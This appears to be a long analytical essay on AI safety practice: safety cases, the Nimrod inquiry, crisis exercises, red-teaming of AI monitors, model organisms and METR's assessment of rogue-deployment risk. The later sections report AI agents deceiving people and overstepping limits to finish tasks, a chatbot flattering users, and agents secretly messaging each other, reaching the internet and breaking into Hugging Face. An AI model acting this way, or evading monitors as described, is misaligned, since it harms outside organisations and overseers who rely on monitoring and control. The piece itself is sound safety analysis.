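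Mylius is therefore right that an unsystematic search can't provide a high level of assurance, but a systematic one doesn't guarantee it either. A lab that argues its system is safe because it has dealt with every hazard on its list is assuming that the list is complete, which it can't establish from the list itself.

Potts and colleagues recommend that teams record the issues they exclude and regularly review whether the boundary should move. In the FMEA workshop, someone asked whether patients understood their treatment. The group "parked" the question because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise, and it never reached the final list, although earlier work had identified it as a central safety issue. A lab could keep its own list of parked concerns, with a person responsible for each and a date to review it.

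## Safety cases: arguing that a system is safe enough

Once a lab has listed its hazards and built safeguards against them, someone has to decide whether to go ahead. A safety case sets out the argument and evidence for going ahead so that other people can check them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator.

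The older approach was to make companies follow detailed rules. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a British committee concluded in the 1970s that such rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to show how it meets that goal.

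Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases, after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) closely links their later spread to well-known accidents in other industries. A method for dealing with hazards in advance therefore spread largely in response to accidents.

### The parts of a case and the burden of proof

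A safety case starts with a top claim about an outcome, such as "the risk to patients from this agent is acceptably low". "We followed the industry standard" is not enough, because a company can follow a standard and still hurt people. The context states where and when the claim is supposed to hold, such as for one version of the agent with one set of passwords. Sub-claims break the top claim into statements small enough to check, and each needs evidence, such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports each sub-claim and why the sub-claims together support the top claim.

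A good case also lists its defeaters, which are possible reasons to reject the argument. BlackBerry QNX, a company that writes safety cases for its operating systems, distinguishes three kinds of doubt. Suppose the hospital company claims that its agent can't open the live database, and its evidence is that a login with the agent's password failed on Monday. A rebutting doubt is that the claim is false, perhaps because someone has seen the agent open the database. An undermining doubt is that the evidence is bad, perhaps because the tester mistyped the password. An undercutting doubt is that the evidence is sound but doesn't support the claim, perhaps because the company issued a new password on Tuesday.

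Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Suppose nobody at the hospital company has ever tried to restore a backup. In an ordinary planning meeting, an engineer who wants to delay the launch has to give some reason to think the backups are broken. In a safety case, the sub-claim "we can restore any lost appointment within an hour" has no evidence, so the company can't launch until somebody tests it.

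A safety case only has to show that a system is safe enough, so it is not the guarantee against error that Wildavsky objected to. In Britain, "safe enough" usually means the company has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company must reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Sujan and colleagues trace the principle to a 1949 court case about the death of a National Coal Board employee.

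### A small safety case in full

The lab that plans to run 400 hacking tests over a weekend could write a safety case for them. Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, advise developers to argue that the risks are controlled, rather than that the system is safe. The lab therefore chooses a top claim that it might be able to support: "The chance that this weekend's tests harm anyone outside the lab and its partner is below 1 in 100,000." No amount of evidence could establish the stronger claim that the tests cannot harm outside parties.

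The context is one version of the model, running from Saturday morning to Sunday night in 400 environments that the partner built from one template. If anyone changes the model, its tools or the network, the lab has to review the case before continuing the run.

The lab has three barriers. The environments have no internet connection, a filter at the edge of the partner's network blocks any traffic that gets out anyway, and a duty engineer stops the runs if the monitoring program raises an alarm. An agent can harm an outsider only if all three fail.

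| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The environments are open to the internet on at most 1 weekend in 100 | The lab set up the environments afresh 300 times and could never reach a server outside | The partner has changed the template since |
| 2. The filter fails on at most 1 weekend in 100 | The lab set up the filter afresh 300 times, and it blocked harmless test traffic every time | The test traffic was of a kind that is easy to block |
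| 3. The alarm or the engineer fails on at most 1 weekend in 100 | The lab staged 300 alarms, and an engineer stopped the runs within ten minutes every time | An agent can do serious harm in five minutes |
| 4. The barriers fail independently | A diagram shows three separate parts | All three parts take their settings from one file |
| 5. Agents can reach outsiders only through the network | A hazard analysis found no other route | An employee copies an agent's file to an office computer |

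By the rule of three, 300 clean trials support a failure rate below about 1 in 100, so the lab has reasonable evidence for each of the first three sub-claims. If the barriers are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or once in a million weekends. This is a tenth of the rate the top claim allows.

The argument depends most on the fourth sub-claim, because without it the lab can't multiply the three probabilities. Yet the lab has only a diagram to support this sub-claim, compared with 900 trials for the other barrier claims.

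### When barriers share a cause

Suppose that on 1 weekend in 1,000 someone loads the wrong settings file, which opens the environments, turns off the filter and disconnects the monitor. Each barrier still fails 1% of the time overall, so the 300 trials of each would give much the same results. But all three barriers now fail together about once in 1,000 weekends, which is a thousand times as often as the lab calculated and a hundred times as often as its top claim allows.

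Let *s* be the chance of the shared cause, and *q* the chance that a barrier fails by itself when the shared cause is absent. The chance that all three fail is *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*³. Here *s* is 0.001 and *q* is about 0.009, which makes each barrier's total failure rate about 1%. The second term is less than one in a million, so almost all of the risk comes from *s*. Halving *s* would almost halve the risk, while making each barrier's own faults ten times rarer would reduce it only from about 1 in 999 to 1 in 1,000.

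The lab can't measure a small *s* by waiting. To show by the rule of three that the shared cause occurs on fewer than 1 weekend in 100,000, it would need 300,000 clean weekends, or more than 5,700 years. Its evidence has to come from how it builds the barriers. It could run the filter on its own equipment with its own settings, and have someone who doesn't work for the partner connect the monitor. It could also load the wrong settings file on purpose, with no agents running, and see which barriers still work.

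A capable model can itself be a shared cause of barrier failures. If a model is good enough at hacking to get past one barrier, it is probably better than average at getting past the next. Chemical plants don't have this problem, because leaking gas doesn't adapt its behavior to get past valves. The lab therefore can't learn much from trials with harmless test traffic about how often its barriers would fail against its best model.

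Some researchers have proposed methods for calculating how confident a reviewer should be in a whole safety argument. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of these methods and found that only two came with any empirical assessment. For nine of the twelve, they constructed examples in which the method gave an implausible result. The arithmetic in the lab's case is useful for finding the sub-claim that matters most, but it would be a mistake to trust its figure of one in a million.

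### Safety cases for AI models

Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made an early proposal for using safety cases in frontier AI. They sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. In the sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

The developer in the sketch argues that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried, which is called an inability argument. Experts work out which abilities a model would need to cause such harm and set a red line for each, and the developer tests whether the model crosses any. People often find ways to get more out of a model after release, so the developer leaves a margin for a year of better prompts and tools and for some further training. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer has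 to write a new case.

No test can measure a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, so the case depends mainly on the inference that a model that stayed below the red lines can't contribute to mass deaths, much as the lab's case depended on independence. That inference is uncertain because the experts may have missed a route to harm and tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be good enough, even for near-future models.

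A safety case could still improve on a frontier safety framework alone. A company writing one for a particular model would have to explain why the model is safe enough if it falls below the framework's thresholds. The company would have to defend in writing some of the assumptions that Collman and colleagues criticize, such as the assumption that the routes to harm it can foresee are the ones that matter.

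Inability arguments stop working once models can do serious harm. A developer then has to argue that its safeguards are effective or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to make those arguments reliably. Safety cases are also slow to produce. Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage, its first safety case about misalignment, took six months, and developers now replace models faster than that.

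*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases one of its research topics in 2024, and that its researchers have since published sketches and templates. One template is for arguing that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their frameworks.

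*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, explains why the classic method fits AI badly. Engineers design a reactor to a specification, whereas AI developers discover much of what a model can do after they have trained it. A company that builds a product on someone else's model has a further problem, because the supplier can change the model without telling the company, leaving it with a safety case for a system that is no longer running.

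Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates linked to live measurements, so developers can keep a case up to date. Templates would save time and make cases easier to compare. They could also make writing a case a mechanical exercise, a problem Haddon-Cave found in the British military. Many of the military's cases followed the same format, and secretaries at outside consulting firms had prepared some of them.

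### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Most AI safety cases instead concern the decision to release a finished model, and the main evidence is that tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in testing.

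They also object to how some of the arguments are constructed. In one published template, the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Without that argument, reviewers can easily miss reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the possibility that the tests used the wrong tools.

Feakins and colleagues argue that researchers who recommend safety cases because nuclear power and aviation use them must also adopt those industries' methods. Otherwise, the record of those industries is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

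The containment failures of 2026 support the complaint about timing, because even an excellent argument that the models were safe to release would not have covered internal tests. A case begun at the design stage could have covered the test environments, but only if someone had thought to include them. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the AI work, including the paper by Buhl and colleagues, mentions the rest of a system's life, but they find the discussion brief.

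According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects instead that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This describes the ideal fairly, but people who do the work badly may still argue for a conclusion they have already reached.

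Departing from established practice matters only if that practice works. Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote the critique, has been unusually frank that there is little evidence it does.

### Whether safety cases reduce harm

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for research on whether companies would do more good by spending the money and effort that go into a safety case on other safety work, and found very little. All three work on safety cases at York, which did much to develop the method, so they had every reason to report good evidence if it existed. They also think safety cases very likely have some effect, if only because they take money away from something else.

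NASA sponsored a 2017 study by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*. "Assurance case" is a broader term than "safety case" and also covers properties such as security. According to Habli and colleagues, the study draws seven claims from the literature and from interviews, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, divide up responsibility better and organize information better. Another claim, that they are "successful where suitable", would be hard to disprove. None of the seven is a direct claim that fewer people get hurt. The study is based on what practitioners and earlier writers reported and does not compare outcomes.

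Sujan and colleagues reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. These industries had adopted safety cases because stating one's reasoning seems obviously better than leaving it unstated. The review found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases works better than other regulation. An official review of Britain's rules on major chemical hazards, which require something similar to a safety case, found no direct evidence that the rules had made accidents less likely. Serious train accidents kept declining after the railways adopted safety cases, but the government was privatizing the railways at about the same time, so nobody can separate the two effects.

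Detailed rules can work very well without a safety case. Regulators certify airliners this way, and airliners have extremely few accidents. But aviation's rules draw on a long accident record, which frontier AI lacks. A safety case may therefore be more useful to an AI developer than to an aircraft manufacturer, although nobody has tested this inference.

Better data would be hard to get even with more funding. Accidents are rare, and *Ethical Assurance* (2021) notes that industries develop their cases in very different ways, which makes it difficult to tell which part of the process helps.

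The most detailed study of safety cases in use was done in British hospitals. Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, followed nine National Health Service sites that tried the method between 2011 and 2016. Each team chose a stage of care, such as prescribing for newly admitted patients, and wrote a safety case for the hospital's senior leaders. The researchers did 143 interviews and analysed 13 completed cases.

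The teams found hazards, including some that people who had worked in the hospital for years hadn't noticed. The median case listed 22 ways in which care could fail, and one listed 99. Most sites then introduced some new safeguards. But the work was slow and required skills that hospital staff didn't have. One submission ran to 360 pages, including appendices, and one site never finished its case. The researchers don't say how much money the work cost.

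None of the 13 cases clearly claimed that the system was safe and backed the claim with a convincing argument. Some teams listed what they had done instead of showing how safe the result was. Others used the case to tell the board that a system was unsafe, hoping to get money or staff to fix it. That may have been the more valuable use, but it was possible only because the teams were willing to report bad news. A company whose launch depends on the case has less reason to admit that its system is unsafe.

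The response from hospital leaders shows that a list of foreseen failures may not lead to action. They had to choose between addressing hazards that a team had predicted and problems that had already hurt patients, and the existing problems could easily take priority. One leader compared this to a council that puts in a pedestrian crossing only after "waiting for the fatality to occur". The hospital's own board also lacked the power to fix some of the hazards, such as too few staff.

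The study by Liberati and colleagues is reasonable evidence that writing a safety case helps people find hazards. It is weaker evidence that writing one changes what they do, because the study had no comparison group. The researchers could not measure whether patients were safer, and some sites claimed improvements that did not hold up statistically. No regulator was going to judge the safety cases, so the hospitals may have felt less pressure to act than a nuclear operator would.

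### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no automatic fire-suppression system. The design flaws were decades old. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft in 2005.

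The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. The executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is available as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* and calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

The case listed the fatal hazard as number 73. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, never assessed it properly and left it marked "Open" and "Unclassified", along with a large share of the others. At the handover meetings, BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's Nimrod team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and later rated hazard 73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, approved the work without reading any of the reports.

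There was also a precursor in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The inquiry thought this should have been a wake-up call. The aircraft had flown for 30 years, and the people who worked on the safety case assumed that it was "safe anyway". They treated its long record as strong evidence against a rare failure, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. That judgment benefits from hindsight, but fuel next to a very hot pipe is a fairly obvious danger, and somebody had already written it down. In terms of the four levels of evidence, the actual safety case included the right risk but didn't change what anyone built.

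Much of this was also avoidable because the faults in the RAF's safety case were already known. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard that companies hired outsiders to write their safety cases, and that auditors checked paperwork instead of what happened in practice. BAE took four years to produce the RAF's case and charged several hundred thousand pounds, and very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew it existed.

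Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. The inquiry recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short and involve the people who operate the equipment. It also recommended renaming them "risk cases", but the ministry later rejected this, according to Feakins and colleagues. The ministry did set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. DE&S, the ministry's equipment organization, counts the regulator among the most significant results of the inquiry.

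### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

Nancy Leveson, who wrote the STPA handbook with Thomas, has long criticized safety cases because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will probably look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Habli and colleagues reject some common criticisms of safety cases but call this one credible. The Nimrod case is a good example of the problem.

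Supporters of safety cases reply that independent challenge can correct the bias. In established British industries, independent assessors usually look for faults in the argument. A developer can also build the challenge into the writing. BlackBerry QNX asks its engineers to argue that the system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias leads them towards problems, and then tries to eliminate each of their arguments. This resembles a pre-mortem. The company believes that the approach makes its cases more honest, but this is an assessment of its own method.

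The reply is sound in principle, but QinetiQ was an independent adviser too. In theory, three organizations could have caught hazard 73. If each had a 10% chance of missing it, independently of the others, all three would have missed it only once in a thousand times. But a shared belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway could lead all three to miss it, just as the wrong settings file disabled all three of the lab's barriers. A fourth organization with the same belief would have helped very little.

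An outside reviewer may fail for the same reasons as the AI lab under review, in less obvious ways. The reviewer may see only the evidence the lab chooses to provide, rely on the same test results, or hope for another contract. Skilled reviewers may also be scarce. Kelly, whom Haddon-Cave cites, thinks that people who can challenge a safety case are too often missing, even where others can write one. Reviewers also cost money, and one critic whom Sujan and colleagues cite opposed safety cases for the American petrochemical industry because its regulator lacked the resources to review them.

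A lab can test whether its reviewers would notice a problem by giving them a safety case with a serious flaw deliberately planted in it, such as a missing test result or a hazard marked as closed without evidence. It could then withdraw the flawed version before anyone uses it to make a decision. If the reviewers approve it, the lab learns, without an accident, that their approval is weak evidence of safety.

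## Rehearsed failures: exercises, red teams and outside assessments

A lab that plants a flaw in a safety case to test its reviewers deliberately creates a small failure so it can learn from it safely. Larger rehearsals work the same way. In a tabletop exercise, people act out a crisis, and in red teaming, they try to make a safeguard fail. Researchers also train models to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour, and outside assessors can test a whole company's models and defences. People learn things from these methods that they couldn't from a written analysis, but somebody has to design each rehearsal, and a real failure may look quite different.

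### Talking through a crisis and practising the response

In a tabletop exercise, participants receive news of an invented crisis and describe what they would do. Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, note that this takes much less work than a technical exercise on simulated computer networks and also suits managers. In an operation-based exercise, such as a drill, staff carry out the response, usually in real time and with their own equipment.

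Suppose the lab with the weekend hacking tests tries both a tabletop exercise and a drill. At the tabletop, the duty engineer says, "I'd phone the partner and have them cut the connection." In the drill, the engineer calls and finds that the partner's office is closed on Sundays. The tabletop is still an easy way to expose misunderstandings, such as the engineer and the head of evaluations each expecting the other to order the stop.

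In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran the government's first exercise on an AI incident, with companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. The exercise helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact in an emergency, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). That is a modest result, but knowing whom to contact is useful in almost any crisis, including one that nobody foresaw.

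Practice can also reveal weaknesses that a written test misses. *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (Papageorgiou, Brodowski et al., 2025) describes a study in which 19 teams of six clinicians treated a simulated patient with eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that causes seizures. A team's speed in giving the right drug had no measurable relationship to its members' scores on a knowledge test. The faster teams tended to declare the emergency sooner. With only 19 teams, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but it is a reason not to assume that an AI lab's staff will respond well just because they know the procedure.

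### The loss-of-control exercises of 2025

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran tabletop exercises in April and June 2025 about loss of control, which occurs when people can no longer restrain or correct an AI system. Members of an IST working group thought that AI labs were studying the details of this risk while policymakers barely knew what it was. IST used the exercises to test that impression (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026).

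The April exercise took place alongside a technology symposium in Washington. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants played US agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. They first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI lab, then learned of signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence. They had to decide what to believe, whom to work with and how forcefully to respond. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of this, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered every threat.

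The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has changed its account of what the exercises showed. In May 2025 it concluded from the first exercise that current ways of responding to crises might not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. In February 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that the two exercises had revealed a gap in people's knowledge and perception of what loss of control could lead to. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published in August after the AI escapes had become public, reached the broader conclusion that monitoring and response lagged well behind the abilities of current and near-future models.

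The April exercise supports IST's conclusion about response, since people playing government officials found that they had no procedure to follow. It is much weaker evidence about monitoring, because acting out a meeting between agencies doesn't test a lab's monitoring software. The organizers also made the intelligence ambiguous on purpose, so some of the participants' confusion came from the script. IST may well have been right about monitoring, but it would deserve more credit for foresight if it had published that conclusion in 2025.

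Running the same scenario with several groups helps show whether a problem lies in the system or in one group of players. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council recommended a response to an AI crisis. However, a mistake in the scenario affects every run.

### Whether exercises improve later performance

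Emergencies in childbirth are common enough for researchers to measure whether rehearsing them helps. In PROMPT, a programme that began at a hospital in Bristol in 2000, midwives, obstetricians, anaesthetists and others practise handling these emergencies together. Papageorgiou and colleagues reviewed 42 studies of the training, and 37 reported improvements. In one British comparison, the share of babies with a low score on a standard health check five minutes after birth fell from 0.86% (73 of 8,430) before the training to 0.44% (49 of 11,030) after it.

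A trial that introduced the training in 12 Scottish maternity units at different times, in random order, was less encouraging. The share of babies with low scores was 1.32% before the training and 1.59% after it. These crude figures don't reproduce the earlier success. The rise doesn't show that the training did harm, because other things may also have changed over time. A separate review of 11 randomized trials, covering several kinds of medical emergency and more than 300,000 patients, concluded with low certainty that interactive training may make little or no difference to survival.

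Drills can therefore probably reduce harm in some places, but success at one hospital is weak evidence that others will benefit as much. An AI lab has a harder task than any of these hospitals, because obstetric teams practise well-understood treatments for emergencies that doctors have seen many times.

For rare disasters, the evidence on exercises is mostly about how prepared people felt. In March 2017, health services in Manchester held two exercises on mass-casualty attacks. Two months later, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (2020), Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers, 79 of whom had responded to the bombing, and interviewed 21. Those who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared, and some said they used a recently practised plan to coordinate the response.

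Skryabina and colleagues call this strong objective evidence that exercises improved the response. That seems overstated, because their main measures were people's ratings of their own preparation and performance. Staff were not randomly assigned to the exercises, and one of the two exercises was mainly for commanders, who may have been better prepared anyway. The account of the plan is more convincing than the ratings because it explains how practice could have helped.

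### Exercises that foresaw a disaster

The police in Manchester had rehearsed too. In a mock attack on a shopping centre in May 2016, the number of tasks overwhelmed the force duty officer, who takes initial command of a major incident. According to The Independent, another exercise in July 2016 simulated an attack in the same room of the Arena where the bomb went off ten months later.

On the night of the Manchester Arena bombing, the duty officer was struggling with the different roles within 26 minutes, and colleagues had difficulty reaching the officer by phone. The officer denied having been overwhelmed, but Sir John Saunders, who chaired the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), concluded that the officer had too much to do, as reported in Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'*. Greater Manchester Police later accepted that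 it had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the officer's workload.

The health exercises gave staff practice with a plan they could use straight away. The police exercise exposed a flaw in how the force had divided up the work. Practice couldn't fix that, so the force had to give some of the duty officer's tasks to other people.

Exercise Cygnus, an October 2016 simulation of a flu pandemic, produced 22 lessons for the British government. By June 2020, months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had not finished acting on 14 of them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) reports that many of the same lessons had come up in exercises over the previous decade. Officials had moved staff to planning for a no-deal Brexit, but the inquiry found that the work would have missed its deadline anyway. It blamed bureaucracy, the loss of experienced staff and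 limited resources.

The inquiry judged, in hindsight, that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its exercises. But Britain had planned for a flu pandemic and had thought too little about how to stop a new disease from spreading, so completing all 22 lessons from Cygnus would still have left it with a poor strategy for Covid-19. The inquiry nevertheless recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also wanted the government to publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and a plan naming who would do what about the findings.

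### Red teams

A red team attacks a safeguard, so it can find weaknesses that the designers assumed did not exist. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, testing the software that monitors AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher took the place of a misbehaving model and got past existing monitors with modest effort. A diagram of the software might have shown where each monitor was, but not how well it would withstand an attack.

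The exercise also gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage. Anthropic was not monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming, whereas a lab can read much of a model's written reasoning. METR thought that monitors covering those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and that current models would find it very hard to do the same. This conclusion depends on models continuing to reason in writing that people can follow. If they stop, the result from the human attacker becomes more worrying.

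Red team results are hard to turn into a failure rate. Suppose a team tries 20 approaches and the monitor stops 19. A model that chose among the 20 at random would succeed once in 20 attempts on average, but a model that learned which approach worked could use it every time. Even if the monitor stops all 20, the lab doesn't know whether it would stop an approach the team didn't try. The rule of three can't settle this, because it assumes that the test attempts are a fair sample of later ones.

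Many failures also have no attacker. Slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, summarize a 2021 analysis which found that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents were unintentional. These incidents predate today's agents, so the proportion may have changed. Even so, a red team that spends a month attacking a monitor may miss an accidental failure, such as someone forgetting to turn the monitor on in the test environment.

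The people who commission a red team influence what it finds. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that outside experts challenge the government's emergency plans, after hearing that members of one existing expert group had little say in what they examined. An AI lab could let its red team choose some of its own targets.

### Models trained to misbehave

When auditors find nothing wrong with an ordinary model, the model may be sound, or they may have missed a fault. To find out how good their methods are, they need models with known faults, so researchers train models to misbehave in particular ways. They call these "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

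These models also help researchers test possible remedies before trying them on a widely used model with an unknown fault. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used models with four kinds of induced fault, including tendencies to agree with users' mistakes and to exploit loopholes in how a task is scored, to test whether training a model to behave more consistently made each fault better or worse.

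A fault that researchers train into a model may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that narrow training leaves readable traces in a model's internal activity, which help auditors work out what the training was for. It also cites a finding that results from such models depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them. The paper proposes checking how natural a model's internal activity and written reasoning are before using it as a test case.

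A clean audit result can be much less reassuring if the method catches fewer natural faults than planted ones. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden fault. Their method has caught 9 out of 10 planted faults and never raises a false alarm. If it catches natural faults at the same rate and finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 1% (0.01/0.91). But if it would catch only 3 in 10 natural faults, the chance falls only to about 7% (0.07/0.97). The auditors can't tell which figure is right by testing more models with planted faults of the same kind.

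### METR's assessment of four companies

In February and March 2026, METR assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, and published the results that May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and shared private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses companies rather than individual models, using a process METR designed to repeat periodically. Such an assessment can cover internal models that a safety case for a public release would leave out.

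METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It organized its evidence as a detective might:

- **Means:** whether agents were capable of the harmful actions. They could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, especially where it was cheap to check progress. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
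- **Motive:** whether agents might attempt such actions. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity:** whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. Monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied, and it was possible to disable or fool it. The best models still needed written reasoning for hard tasks, which made them easier to monitor.

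METR drew on its own tests, incidents that companies had reported, and the exercise inside Anthropic. It also considered companies' experiments with model organisms, but put little weight on synthetic demonstrations of misbehaviour.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. Two months before the July escapes, METR expected this to change substantially within months as models improved.

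A rogue deployment requires all three conditions but, like the barriers in the lab's safety case, they aren't independent. A model that gets better at stealth gains both means and opportunity. This is a good reason to repeat the assessment, and METR tentatively planned another for late 2026.

METR was unusually open about the limits of its arrangement with the companies. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without METR telling the public, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and then left. Companies could also remove or anonymize private information about themselves, and METR disclosed this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. These edits removed some details that supported METR's main claims.

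The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But METR needs good relations with them to do its work, and it acknowledged that this influenced its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. As a result, readers learn that monitoring varied in quality but can't easily tell which company most needs to improve.

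METR stood by its conclusions despite these limits. But even an open company can tell assessors only what it knows. Anthropic didn't discover until July that one of its models had broken into a real organization's systems in April, so METR could not have considered the incident in its May report.

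## What AI labs fixed only after something went wrong

AI companies were already changing released products after public failures before the break-ins of 2026. These earlier cases are easier to follow because anyone can see what a chatbot writes. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both published explanations of changes they rushed out in 2025, and this table is based mostly on their accounts.

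| Failure | What the company knew before | What was missing | What prompted the fix | How long it took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An April 2025 version of ChatGPT flattered users and endorsed bad ideas | Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off | A test for flattery before release | Users' complaints | OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days |
| ChatGPT's safeguards for users in distress could fail, including with teenagers | OpenAI said later that it had learned over time that they weaken in long conversations | Parental controls | A 16-year-old's death in April 2025 and the parents' lawsuit in August | Controls arrived over five months after the death and about five weeks after the lawsuit |
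| xAI's Grok posted antisemitic abuse in July 2025 | Altered instructions had made Grok post about a supposed "white genocide" in May | A check that caught the effect of new instructions before they went live | The posts themselves | The instructions were live for 16 hours |

The flattery case went much as Wildavsky would have hoped. Users complained immediately, and because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, it could go back to the earlier version. The case of the teenager supports Short's objection that the people harmed by trial and error are often not the ones who learn from it. Parental controls had existed on televisions and games consoles for decades, so developers could have thought of them without an accident.

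Grok's case shows how narrow a reactive fix can be. After an employee changed Grok's instructions without permission in May, xAI promised stricter review of such changes. But the July instructions came in an update to the company's own code.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both published on 26 August, explain how its models broke into another company. The models were taking a very hard hacking test in a sandbox. OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to recognize the problem before the break-in began on 11 July.

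In May, during training, agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another inside OpenAI's systems. By 26 May, some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both behaviours around that time, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know about the messages or understand why they mattered.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about activity in the research environment. According to OpenAI, responders traced the activity to a hacking test and worked out that the agents were exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

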